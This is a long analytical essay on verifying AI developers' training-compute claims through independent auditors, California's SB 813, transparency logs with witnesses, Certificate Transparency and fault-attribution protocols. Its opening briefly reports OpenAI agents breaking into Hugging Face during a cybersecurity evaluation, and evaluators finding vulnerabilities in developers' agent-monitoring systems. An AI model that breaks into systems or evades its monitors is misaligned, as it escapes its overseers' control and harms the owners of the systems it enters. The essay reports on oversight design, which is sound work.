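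METR's best-known inquiry examined how OpenAI agents behaved, reasoned and worked together when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The inquiry relied heavily on free usage from OpenAI, consuming about $400,000 in credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). It also used a model from the same family as the agents.

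The credits were worth less than 1% of METR's new commitments, so METR could probably have paid for them. Its dependence on OpenAI for records of the agents' activity is more serious, because no one else could supply a full set.

METR has been trying to establish general terms for such work. In July it published a note on what access outside investigators might need after an incident and how they should share their findings. In October it proposed ways the public could learn more about the risk of losing control of frontier AI. It also now states in its reviews what the developer was allowed to remove.

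Anthropic has granted more access than most developers have. In October it began giving a METR team "employee-like access", partly because it considers some information, such as compute and training data, too sensitive to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

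Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team needs Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, so Anthropic must define operational dependence fairly narrowly. Under the stricter standard for outside validators of the log, METR meets the financial requirement but only partly meets the infrastructure requirement.

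Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

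Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among a company's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The auditors might come to see things as their hosts do, even if no money changed hands. Chiodo made a similar point about auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, but he also insisted that auditors need access to people more than to documents. An auditor with that access would probably become friends with some of the staff.

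### Unwelcome findings

Defenders of these arrangements can reply that evaluators have published findings that were unwelcome to developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found a number of new vulnerabilities during a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR had published similar findings about Anthropic's monitoring in March.

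Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based another of these reviews on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic even had the right to veto the review. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

So an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still criticise it in public. But the published reviews may be a favourable sample, because readers might never hear of a review that a developer vetoed. METR's November review had better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

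Evaluators may also hold back even when developers have no veto. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several companies, METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. It stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards in future assessments for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. A reader who commented on the report points to a footnote in which, by the reader's account, METR acknowledges that companies could have silently left the process at any time.

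A's auditor would also have to publish a much harsher finding than any of these, one that would in effect accuse A of lying to a regulator about a training run. If G were willing to make that accusation, its right to publish would matter more than its vote, which the other six validators don't need.

### California's certified verifiers

California's SB 813 will give some auditors official status. The governor signed it on 9 September 2026, and it became law that day (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

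GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law's conflict-of-interest rules. A verifier may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The verifier must not depend on the company for its operations or management, and the company must not control its conclusions. Each year the verifier must report any change in its funding that bears on its independence.

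Developers do not have to use a verifier. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments of 24 August that made this clear and removed a proposed state commission on AI safety. If a developer commissions an audit to a recognised standard and someone later sues over harm from its AI, a court can consider the audit but need not treat it as conclusive.

These rules are closer to Gujarat's old system than to the reformed one. The old system also certified auditors and threatened to strike off bad ones, but plants still chose their own auditors. SB 813 usefully bans fees that depend on the result, but a developer that can hire a different verifier next year has little need for such fees. The law's criteria are a minimum, so the agency could add random assignment or repeat checks for designated verifiers. The agency will also have to decide whether free credits and borrowed equipment count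 as operational dependence.

### Making G an outsider

An auditor or an evaluator could become an outsider if the terms of its work changed. F could not, because its business is selling chips to developers, and its invoices would be more useful to the log than its vote. The software firm doesn't need to be a validator either, though outsiders should use a different firm from the developers.

The first change for G would be to have a regulator, or another body that the developers don't control, choose the auditor for each run. The choice would be by lot if there were enough qualified firms. With only three or four, that body could at least bar a firm from auditing the same developer twice in a row.

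The developers could provide the money, as long as they paid it into a common pool and had no say in the fee. If each developer paid in proportion to its declared chip-hours, A would save money by declaring 60 million instead of 108 million. Basing contributions on the number of chips a developer owns or rents would avoid this incentive to underreport. The pool should also pay for the auditor's equipment and computing, and the auditor should sell nothing else to the developers.

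G would need a fixed term, during which only the body that appointed it could dismiss it, and only for stated reasons. The log's voting rules would also have to protect G's seat. G's right of access would need protection too, because if A could cancel G's building pass, G could still vote but would have no way of knowing how to vote.

Finally, somebody else would have to repeat G's checks, and more often than in Gujarat. The colleges there repeated 20% of readings, so if an auditor invented ten, the chance that they would repeat at least one was about 89% (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). A has only one false entry, and a 20% sample would miss it four times out of five. The log may receive only a few large runs a year from each developer, so a second auditor could check them all. That auditor should get its evidence from F or another source outside A, because A's own records would probably lead it to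 the same 50 days.

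## Tamper evidence that outsiders can check without a vote

The auditor G would have only one vote in seven, even with independent funding and secure access to A's records. But G can catch the validators changing an old entry without voting if it has an earlier signed root and a way to compare it with the current log. A regulator, a university or a newspaper could do the same without a seat.

A log is tamper-evident if readers can detect any change to an old entry, and tamper-resistant if such a change is hard to make. A paper seal on a medicine bottle is tamper-evident because anyone can tear it but nobody can easily restore it, while a safe is tamper-resistant. Agreement among validators is a separate property. QBFT, the voting protocol in the seven-validator example, keeps honest validators on the same version of the log, but all seven could agree to replace that version with another.

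### A log with one operator

A transparency log provides tamper evidence without voting. One operator appends entries to a list, builds a Merkle tree over them and regularly signs the root. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, explains that the operator in effect stakes its reputation to give other people time to check the entries. Proof of authority also relies on staked reputation, but that of several validators instead of one operator.

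Google runs a log of this kind for the programming language Go. It records the name, version and hash of every module that passes through Google's download service, and each programmer's copy of Go checks that a module is in the log before using it. Google could still send somebody a doctored module, but it would have to put that module's hash in the public log, where the real author could find it.

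Readers of a transparency log can ask for consistency proofs as well as inclusion proofs. A consistency proof shows that a newer root covers all the entries under an older one, in the same order, with any new entries added only at the end.

### A consistency proof from four entries to six

The four-entry log from the earlier example, in which d2 is A's false entry, has root R4. After two more entries arrive, E's training run (d4) and B's release (d5), the operator signs a new root, R6.

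```
                R6
              /    \
           R4       N45
          /  \      /  \
       N01   N23   L4   L5
       / \   / \   |    |
      L0 L1 L2 L3  d4   d5
      |  |  |  |
      d0 d1 d2 d3
```

A regulator kept the signed R4 and wants to know whether the first four entries are still the same.

1. The operator sends the regulator the signed R6 and the single hash N45.
2. The regulator joins its own R4 to N45 and hashes the pair.
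3. It compares the result with R6.

If they match, nobody has changed the first four entries. Suppose the operator had changed A's entry from 50 days to 90 before signing R6. The left half of the tree would then have a different root. To pass the check, the operator would need a hash that gives the new R6 when joined to the old R4, which would require finding a hash collision.

One hash is enough here because the four old entries exactly fill the left half of the tree. Proving that the log grew from six entries to eight takes three hashes: R4, N45 and N67, the hash over the two newest entries. The regulator joins R4 to N45 and checks that this gives the old root, R6. It then joins N45 to N67, joins R4 to the result, and checks that this gives the new root. Like inclusion proofs, consistency proofs stay short as the log grows.

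Entries in an append-only log can't be erased, so A would correct a mistake by adding a new entry, and both would remain visible. This suits training records but not every kind of record. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable records of conversations with AI models, uses the signed roots found in transparency logs but must allow some changes to existing records, because a conversation can legitimately alter them.

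A could also log only a hash of its entry and keep the original elsewhere. Valsorda's log of encryption keys does this so that nobody can put offensive text into a list that allows no deletions. But readers can't tell whether an operator has lost an original or is refusing to hand it over. If A used this method for its training runs, a regulator should get the original on the day A logs the hash.

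### Two versions of one log

A dishonest operator can sign two different roots for the same number of entries, producing a split view. If A ran its own log, it could show regulators a version with 50 days, to stay under the 10^26 threshold, and show investors a version with 90 days, to justify the money it had raised. Each group could ask for consistency proofs for years, and every proof would pass. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) points out that such a proof only compares what a reader sees now with what the same reader saw before.

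Somebody has to compare what different readers see. According to *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026), existing transparency systems do this with a public bulletin board, a blockchain or messages between auditors. The paper proposes using the users' own contacts instead. This is difficult when users' messages travel through the server they are trying to check, because the server can alter them. In the proposed design, users occasionally meet or call a contact, and either everyone ends up with the same data or somebody obtains proof that the server cheated. The design assumes that all users are always online, so it isn't ready for use.

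A training log would have few serious readers, and regulators in different countries could simply email each other the latest root. The public would find that harder, and so would a customer who wanted to check one entry quickly. Witnesses do the comparison for them in advance. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification that several public witnesses follow, sets out the procedure:

1. The log's operator sends the witness a new signed root, the size of the log when the witness last countersigned it, and a consistency proof between the two.
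2. The witness checks the operator's signature against the public key that it has on file for that log.
3. It checks that the old size matches its own record. If it doesn't, the witness replies with the right size and the operator has to try again.
4. It checks the consistency proof, starting from the root that it stored last time. If the log hasn't grown, the two roots must be identical.
5. It saves the new root, and only then returns a countersignature with the time.

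Suppose a witness has countersigned the 50-day version at six entries. If A asks it to countersign the 90-day version at six entries, step 4 fails and the witness must refuse. It may keep A's request, which carries A's signature and could be evidence of cheating.

The witness must check the old root and save the new one in a single operation. Otherwise two requests could overlap, and the witness might countersign a long version of the log but store a shorter one. An operator could then replace the entries missing from the stored version without the witness noticing.

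Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* makes clear that witnesses never look at the entries, so they would countersign A's 50 days.

#### How many countersignatures to require

Readers decide in advance which witnesses they trust and how many must countersign a root. The overlap rule for validators also applies to witnesses. If a reader requires k countersignatures from w witnesses, a split view is impossible as long as the overlap, 2k − w, is greater than the number of dishonest witnesses.

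Valsorda's keyserver requires countersignatures from two of three witnesses, so two quorums can overlap in a single witness. One dishonest witness colluding with the log is therefore enough to deceive readers, although Valsorda writes that it would take a quorum. The log shows a different version to each of the two honest witnesses, and the dishonest witness countersigns both. Geomys, Valsorda's company, runs both the keyserver and one of the three witnesses, so it could produce this split view without outside help. That is harmless in a demonstration, but the same arrangement in a training log would let a developer vouch for itself.

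Different readers can also require different numbers of countersignatures. In Valsorda's example, a log has ten witnesses, and its users require only three countersignatures. The people who monitor the log then need eight, so that at least one witness (3 + 8 − 10 = 1) has seen both the version shown to users and the version shown to monitors. This again assumes that the shared witness is honest.

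An operator can also hide recent entries by showing someone an old root. A regulator who receives last month's root will see only genuine entries, but none from this month. The regulator can detect this by checking the time on each countersignature. The specification leaves open how monitors should obtain enough countersignatures to be sure they see what everyone else sees.

### The witnesses available in 2026

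Public witnesses exist, but most are still being tested. The Witness Network maintains a shared list of logs, which participating witnesses add automatically. Google runs a development witness and a staging witness, the last step before production, and is still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports that the company has load-tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs, but its production witness has no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users that they may well encounter bugs.

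The first production policy of Sigsum, a free transparency-log project, names three witnesses, run by the companies Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. All three companies have the same parent company, and *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) acknowledges this as a weakness. Transparency.dev describes a network of 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small open-hardware computers kept by custodians around the world. But TrustFabric, a team at Google, operates them all, so they depend on one organisation's reputation.

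Another problem with using Google's witnesses for an AI training log is that Google is a frontier developer, so it would be countersigning its competitors' logs and perhaps its own. The organisers would need to recruit other witnesses, such as national libraries and universities. This should be much easier than finding 13 outside validators, because a witness needs no knowledge of AI, sees no trade secrets and stores one root per log.

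### Certificate authorities that log their own certificates

Certificate Transparency is the largest test of this approach. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that the site belongs to the bank. It relies on a certificate authority, a company that signs a certificate linking the site's name to its public key. Browsers accept certificates from hundreds of authorities, any of which can issue one for any site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and forged a certificate that let them impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. A team at Google developed Certificate Transparency in response. Authorities and others have since logged over 17 billion certificates, according to Cloudflare, which runs some of the logs.

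A certificate authority sends a draft of each certificate to a log before issuing it. The log's operator returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours. The authority puts the promise into the finished certificate, and the browser checks for it. Monitors read the logs and warn website owners about certificates they didn't order.

The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs if a certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer. The logs must have at least two different operators. Treitz found that Safari and Firefox had the same numerical requirements, and that the major browsers each trusted only seven or eight operators.

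Several of these operators are certificate authorities themselves, so the system resembles a training log kept by developers. In 2019 the browsers relied on five operators: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020, *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs*). All except Cloudflare also issue certificates. Chrome's rule requires two different operators, but neither has to be independent of the authority that issued the certificate.

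In practice, certificate authorities do use their own logs. In *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, Valsorda (April 2026) reported that DigiCert used its own logs and Google's, and that Sectigo used one of its own and one of Google's. Until April 2022, Chrome required at least one Google log for every certificate. O'Brien (2022), in *Chrome CT Policy Update*, announced that logs from any two distinct operators would be enough. An engineer at Google's own certificate authority told Valsorda in a reply that its software still needed updating to reflect the change. So an outside operator often holds a second copy, but partly because authorities are still following Chrome's old rule.

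If training logs followed Chrome's rule, developer A could comply by recording its runs in its own log and developer B's, without involving an outsider.

Treitz also built a formal model of the system and used automated proofs to determine whom users must still trust. The basic version depends on honest log operators. A corrupt authority can issue a false certificate, and a corrupt log operator can promise to include it but then hide it from monitors. Browsers do not check inclusion themselves, partly because asking a log about a certificate would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Chrome users can also opt in to sending Google a random selection of certificates and promises, which Google checks against the logs. Treitz found that this removes the need to trust the log operators, while an academic proposal for exchanging signed roots does not.

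A training log could avoid much of this difficulty. It would receive so few entries that the operator could add each one immediately and return an inclusion proof instead of a promise. Valsorda's keyserver already works that way.

#### Who keeps the log operators honest

Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires new operators to assert that they are organisationally independent of existing ones. Google tests logs before accepting them, checks whether each log looks the same from every vantage point and keeps querying them afterwards. It can remove a log at any time and for any reason.

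Under these rules, even an honest operator's log can be disqualified by accident. A single flipped bit, caused by faulty hardware or a cosmic ray, has been enough, because operators can't repair a signed history. Cloudflare's logs had a long outage in November 2023 after a data centre lost power. The organisers of a training log should expect accidents that look like tampering. They would need a public procedure for closing a damaged log and starting another, so that a dishonest developer couldn't pass off tampering as an accident.

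Certificate Transparency is therefore good evidence that companies can run logs of their own industry's conduct, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without a powerful body watching. Google's position is also unusual, since it makes the browser, runs logs and issues certificates.

### Symantec's test certificates

In 2015 the logs exposed a serious failure at Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. Google learned in mid-September that Thawte, a Symantec brand, had issued a draft certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. The certificate was in the public logs, SecurityWeek reported, because Chrome had required logging for "extended validation" certificates, a premium type, since that January.

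Symantec investigated and admitted to 23 unauthorised test certificates affecting five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) recounts that Google found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec audited again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

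Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, explain why its first investigation had missed so many, and hire an outside auditor. In 2017, after another dispute over about 30,000 certificates, Chrome's developers announced that they would gradually stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates. Ars Technica noted that these had made up more than 30% of valid certificates by volume in 2015.

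Google found what Symantec's own investigators had missed, without a vote or access to Symantec's offices. But it could recognise the google.com certificate as false only because it knew which certificates it had ordered. A training log has no obvious equivalent of the website owner. If G reads that A trained for 50 days, G can't check that figure unless F shares its invoices.

The case also depended on Symantec having logged the certificates. Sleevi wrote that logging Symantec's non-premium certificates, which were the majority, might have revealed the problem sooner.

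### Browsers refuse what is not in a log

Certificate authorities log certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* says this applies to every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018. For years, authorities could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking Chrome's rules, but the certificate would not work in the browser. Chrome's programme did not require authorities to log every certificate until June 2026, according to DigiCert.

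A certificate is useful only if other people's browsers accept it, but a trained model is useful to its developer as soon as it works, even if no one else knows it exists. Developer A can use an unlogged model to write code or do research without ever showing it to a customer.

Cloud companies and customers could still refuse to use unlogged models. Suppose A wants F to offer its new model to customers. A gives F the weights and an inclusion proof for a log entry that contains the hash of those weights. F hashes the weights, checks the proof and its countersignatures, and refuses to run the model if anything is missing. Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its weights, so each version would need its own entry.

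This would work only when the party that refuses has the weights. A customer who uses a model on A's own servers gets its answers but not its weights, so A could show that customer a valid proof for one model and run another.

Refusing unlogged models would also cost cloud companies more than the browsers' policy costs browsers. A website owner whose certificate fails can get another one within minutes, so Chrome loses little by enforcing its policy. A cloud company that turns away one of the best models may lose customers to a competitor that accepts it. If the cloud companies agreed to refuse together, they could face the same boycott claims as developers who exclude a rival from the log. A government could go first by buying only logged models, and the largest customers could copy its contract terms.

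Even under a strict refusal policy, A would only have to add an entry before release. By then the training run would be over, and A could still write 50 days instead of 90. A cloud company could require an entry before allowing a long training job on its chips, but that would not affect developers that train on their own chips.

### Whether a training log needs consensus

Payment systems need consensus because two transactions can conflict. If someone promises the same coin to both B and C, everyone has to agree on which payment came first, or both recipients will think they have been paid. Training entries don't normally conflict. Each developer logs only its own runs, and an entry is equally true or false whether it comes before or after another developer's. Two developers might declare the same rented chips, but a reader can spot this by comparing their logs, without knowing which entry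 came first.

Developers A to E could therefore each keep a transparency log and share seven outside witnesses. Readers would require countersignatures from five of the witnesses. G could keep a sixth log for its audit findings. The table compares this arrangement with a QBFT chain that has seven validators and a quorum of five.

| | Chain with seven validators | Five logs with seven shared witnesses |
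|---|---|---|
| Work involved | Seven organisations run consensus software and store every entry | Five developers run simple logs, and each witness stores five roots |
| Stoppage | Three silent validators stop everyone's entries | A developer can stop its own log, and three silent witnesses stop new roots from getting enough countersignatures |
| Conflicting records | Possible with three dishonest validators | Possible with one dishonest developer and three dishonest witnesses |
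| Blocking an entry | Three validators can do it | Only the log's operator can single out an entry |
| Seats for developers | As many as the organisers allow | None among the witnesses |

Neither arrangement would cost much by the standards of frontier AI. Feisty Duck reports that Tuscolo, a modern certificate log, costs about $10,000 a year to run. Five logs at that price would cost $50,000 a year, or about 0.02% of the $216 million that A's run was worth to F. A training log would also be far smaller than a certificate log. The larger benefit is easier coordination, since the developers would not need to install the same software or agree on when to update it.

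Separate logs limit the damage from a stoppage, because the other four continue if A switches off its log. To make a stoppage easy to notice, the rules could require every operator to publish a fresh root each day even when it has nothing to add, as Valsorda's keyserver does. Three missing witnesses would affect every developer, but developers could keep adding entries and collect the countersignatures later.

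The numbers for conflicting records are the same in both columns, but the organisations differ. In the original example, six of the seven validators are developers or depend on them. All seven witnesses could be outsiders, because a witness needs no inside knowledge. They would see only hashes, so A would have no secrets to protect from them and there would be fewer antitrust concerns.

G would also benefit, because with its own log it could publish a report that A had trained for 90 days and collect countersignatures without asking any developer.

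Consensus has some advantages. Validators can check an entry before it becomes final, so F could at least vote against A's 50 days. QBFT also keeps working after a dishonest proposer sends out two versions, because the vote decides between them. Witnesses have no such vote, so if A shows one version to four witnesses and another to the other three, neither version can get five countersignatures and A's log is permanently stuck. That seems acceptable, since A caused the problem and only A's log is affected.

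Separate logs might not be enough if the developers agreed to a fixed yearly limit on their combined compute. Two entries might fit under the limit separately but exceed it together, and the developers would then need a common order to decide whose run had to wait. For a plain record of who trained what, separate logs with shared witnesses look like the better choice.

### If all seven validators rewrite history

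The organisers might still prefer a joint chain, perhaps because a single record is easier to explain. They would then also need outside witnesses. Suppose it is 2028 and journalists are about to publish F's invoices, which prove that A trained for 90 days. The seven validators decide to change the old entry from 50 days to 90 and claim it was always 90.

They edit the entry, recompute every later hash, re-sign all the blocks with their own keys and delete the old copies. The new chain passes every QBFT check, so a newcomer who downloads it will find correct links and at least five valid signatures on every block. The log now contains the true figure, but the evidence that A lied is gone.

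Outsiders can detect the change only if they already hold a signed root from before it. If each block included the root of a Merkle tree over all entries, a witness could compare its stored root with the new chain. No valid consistency proof would connect the two, so the witness would refuse to countersign. An archive or a regulator with an old root could detect the change in the same way. The validators couldn't easily dismiss the old root as a fake, because it would carry their signatures.

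The validators could also publish roots where they can't withdraw them, such as on a large public blockchain or in a newspaper. Surety, a timestamping company, began printing a weekly hash in the New York Times in 1995. A forger who wanted to alter a record from before a particular issue would have to replace that issue in libraries around the world. If the validators publish a root only once a month and nobody else keeps one, they have up to a month to rewrite a new entry undetected.

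A stored root reveals that the history has changed, but not what the original entries were. To show that the entry once gave 50 days, someone must have kept the entry and its inclusion proof. An archive should therefore store full copies where confidentiality allows, and A's regulator should keep the proof for every entry it relies on.

Finally, someone other than the validators has to keep the list of witnesses. A witness that has never seen a log accepts the first properly signed root it receives, because it has no earlier root to compare. If the seven validators controlled the list, they could rewrite the chain, recruit seven new witnesses and tell readers to switch to them. Sigsum's maintainers guard against silent changes by never altering a published list of witnesses and giving each new list a new name. Browser makers decide which certificate logs to trust. Regulators could publish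 the witnesses' keys for a training log and announce any replacement well in advance.

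## Proving who signed false records, and who can punish them

If all seven validators rewrite A's old entry from 50 days to 90, a regulator with an earlier signed root can prove that the log has changed. Finding out who changed it is harder, because every validator can blame the other six, and C might claim that it copied the new version from A. A log provides accountability if an outsider who trusts none of the validators can work out from the records which of them broke the rules and prove it to anyone else.

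With a quorum of five, QBFT prevents conflicting records as long as no more than two validators are dishonest. Accountability matters when three or more are dishonest. It does not block conflicting records, and it deters cheating only if validators expect to be exposed and punished.

### Exposed or only suspected

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a general system for identifying computers that misbehave. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives. Any other computer can request that log, run the recorded inputs through a correct copy of the software and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, the log proves that its owner departed from the protocol. The system must also let an honest computer refute any false accusation. In a log kept by competitors, this matters almost as much as detection, because one competitor would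 gain from a false charge against another.

PeerReview exposes a computer only when there is proof, such as two signed statements that contradict each other. A computer that fails to answer is only marked as suspected, because the network may have delayed its reply. It can clear itself at any time by replying, so a dishonest validator risks less by not answering than by lying.

To be exposed, a fault also has to affect somebody honest. If A sends B a message that reveals A's cheating and B tells no one, B is an accomplice, and that message can't expose A. In the example log, six of the seven validators are developers or depend on them, so most messages that reveal cheating would pass between potential accomplices.

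Haeberlen and colleagues add that accountability is not enough when a fault does immediate and irreversible damage, such as when a cash machine pays out money by mistake. A false training entry usually does its damage more slowly, by keeping a model from being subject to rules that should apply to it. Exposing the false entry a year later would still be useful, though less so if the model had been in use all that time.

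Some joint ledgers run on simpler protocols, which assume that validators may crash but never lie. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) points out that one liar is enough to make the records conflict in such a protocol. It defines accountability as requiring an efficient procedure that audits the validators' records. If consistency has failed, the procedure must name at least one culprit and give irrefutable proof against everyone it names. If consistency has held, it must name nobody.

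### What overlapping votes can prove

*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) works out how many culprits an investigator can identify in several protocols after too many validators have cheated. For PBFT with signed messages and seven validators, the investigator can identify at least three, provided that no more than four cheated and one honest validator hands over its records.

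In the earlier case, A to D collude against three outsiders, G, H and J, and vote for two versions of A's entry.

- The 50-day version has votes from A, B, C, D and G.
- The 90-day version has votes from A, B, C, D and H.

An honest validator never votes for two versions in the same round, so everyone on both lists is guilty. Any two quorums share at least three validators, and these two share four. G and H are each on only one list, so neither is a suspect.

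A more careful group would spread the fraud over two rounds. In the first, A, B, C, D and G vote for the 50-day version, and G adds it to its copy. The colluders then behave as if the round had failed. D takes over as proposer and collects signed reports from five validators about what they had voted for. A to D falsely report that they had not seen enough votes for any version, and H truthfully reports the same. D then proposes the 90-day version, which H and J have no reason to refuse.

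The final votes alone no longer prove guilt, because an honest validator may sometimes change its vote between rounds. But A to D signed second-stage votes for the 50-day version, which the rules allow only after a validator has seen five first-stage votes. Their reports contradict those votes, and H has a copy of the reports because D had to attach them to the new proposal.

The method stops working if five or more validators are dishonest. Five alone make a quorum, so they can hold a round of voting that no honest validator sees and keep the incriminating reports to themselves. Sheng and colleagues prove that an investigator then can't be sure of identifying any of the dishonest validators, even with the records of every honest one. In the original line-up, six validators, A to F, might all collude.

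Small technical choices also affect whether cheating can be proved. One version of PBFT replaces some signatures with codes computed from a secret that the sender and receiver share. The receiver could have produced such a code itself, so the code can't prove to anyone else who sent it. With that version, if three of the seven validators cheat, an investigator may be unable to prove that any of them did. In HotStuff, a related protocol, including one extra number in each vote raises the number of provable culprits from one to three. Such details don't affect a protocol's ordinary security, so organisers who compare only security and speed could easily pick a protocol that leaves no evidence.

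QBFT's blocks keep the final signatures but not the reports validators send between rounds. Shamis and colleagues conclude that Besu's variants of PBFT cannot assign blame. That seems slightly too strong, because two conflicting blocks from the same round should still be evidence against anyone who signed both. But colluders could avoid this by signing the conflicting blocks in different rounds.

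### IA-CCF keeps the evidence in the ledger

IA-CCF is a research prototype, mainly from Microsoft. Shamis and colleagues designed it to identify individual culprits even if every validator is dishonest. It stores the validators' signed votes in the ledger alongside the entries, and it gives whoever submits an entry a receipt that the validators can't change later. With seven validators, A's entry would go through these steps:

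1. A signs its entry and sends it to all the validators.
2. The current proposer adds the entry to the ledger and signs a proposal containing a Merkle root of the ledger.
3. The other validators repeat the calculation. If they get the same result, they sign a vote.
4. Once a validator has seen signed messages from five validators, including the proposer, it reveals a random number whose hash was in its own signed message. This counts as its second vote and saves it a second signature.
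5. A gets a receipt with five validators' signatures and a short Merkle proof that its entry is at, say, position 3.
6. Soon afterwards, the proposer writes the votes and the random numbers into the ledger.

Because the signed messages depend on the ledger's root, each one commits its signer to the whole history up to that point.

#### Auditing the rewritten log

Suppose that A's regulator holds the receipt for the 50-day entry at position 3, with signatures from A, B, C, D and E. In 2028 the log gives 90 days at that position. Anyone can carry out the audit:

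1. The auditor checks the five signatures on the receipt against the list of validators at the time.
2. It asks the enforcer to get the relevant part of the ledger from the validators that signed.
3. It checks that this part of the ledger is in the right form and contains valid votes.
4. It compares position 3 with the receipt.
5. If everything matches so far, it starts from an old snapshot of the data and repeats the ledger's calculations, in case all the validators agreed on a wrong result.

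Here the audit ends at step 4. The new votes for position 3 come from C, D, E, F and G, so C, D and E signed both versions. If the old and new votes are from the same round, signing both is enough to convict them. If they are from different rounds, the ledger must also contain five signed reports from the change of round, none of which mentions the 50-day entry. At least three of the five reporters signed the receipt, so their reports were false.

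The receipt and the piece of ledger together form what Shamis and colleagues call a universal proof of misbehaviour, which anyone can check without trusting the auditor.

The auditor can catch a different fraud by repeating the calculations. Suppose the log keeps a running total of compute for each model, and A declares 12 more days of fine-tuning on the same cluster. The total should rise from 8.6 × 10^25 to about 1.07 × 10^26 operations, above California's threshold. If the validators agree to record 9.7 × 10^25 instead, the auditor will see that the sum is wrong and can blame every validator that signed it.

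An auditor can be sure of naming only three of the seven validators. All seven may have helped to rewrite A's entry, but each set of votes contains only five names, and the group can arrange the signatures so that only three validators appear in both sets. It might choose its least important members for this. In the example, A, B, F and G escape the charge of voting twice. There is still evidence against A, because it had to sign the new version of its own entry, so its signature is on both the 50-day and 90-day versions. The three named validators might also tell the enforcer about the other four in return for a smaller penalty.

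#### Validators that have left

To check an old receipt, a reader needs to know who the validators were at the time. IA-CCF records every change of membership in the ledger, and each receipt refers to the latest change. A reader can follow the changes back to the original list, so a validator that leaves the group remains answerable for what it signed. It should delete its private key when it leaves, so that nobody can steal it and sign records in its name.

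A single change can add or remove at most two of the seven validators, and five validators on the old list must sign the ledger records that put it into effect. If A to D tried to install a list with only their own names, as they could with Besu's emergency procedure, they would have no valid receipt for the change, so readers who checked would reject the new list.

#### The cost of keeping evidence

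IA-CCF processed 47,841 transactions a second in a test with four validators on a dedicated cluster. Without receipts, it processed 51,209, about 7% more. When Shamis and colleagues added PeerReview's method to the same system, throughput was about ten times lower because the validators had to sign every message.

A training log would get so few entries that it could use either method. The small size of the receipts is more useful than the speed. A receipt takes up 623 bytes with four validators and 1,565 with ten, so a regulator could easily keep every receipt the log issued.

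### What IA-CCF needs from outsiders

None of this works unless somebody holds a receipt that contradicts the ledger. IA-CCF sends the receipt to whoever submitted the entry, which in a training log is the developer. Developer A might have the only receipt for its own false entry, and would be unlikely to hand it over. The log's rules should therefore require a copy of every receipt to be sent to the regulator, and preferably to an archive as well.

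The enforcer also has to get the ledger. In IA-CCF, it first contacts the validators that signed the latest receipt, and correct ones should respond within minutes. If a validator doesn't, the enforcer gives the organisation behind it a deadline, perhaps of several days, and penalises the organisation for missing it. Without this penalty, dishonest validators could escape punishment by deleting the ledger. An honest but slow organisation might be penalised too, so Shamis and colleagues recommend a generous deadline.

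A training log could avoid most of this difficulty. A ledger of payments may be too large for a court to store, but a few hundred training entries a year would take up little space. The enforcer could receive a full copy as the log grows, with hashes in place of trade secrets, so it would not have to demand the log later. It would still have to demand the original records behind the hashes.

IA-CCF does not penalise validators for withholding receipts. Three silent validators can prevent A's entry from becoming final, and an outsider can't tell their silence from a network problem. Shamis and colleagues suggest, as future work, having the enforcer monitor requests and set deadlines for receipts. The organisers of a training log could also let A send its entry directly to the regulator, so that B, C and D couldn't make A miss a filing deadline by withholding its receipt.

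A validator may also claim that a thief used its key. Under IA-CCF, the organisation behind the validator still takes the blame, so it has a good reason to protect its keys. The enforcer punishes an auditor whose proof is wrong. This discourages nuisance claims, but it could deter a university or a newspaper from auditing at all.

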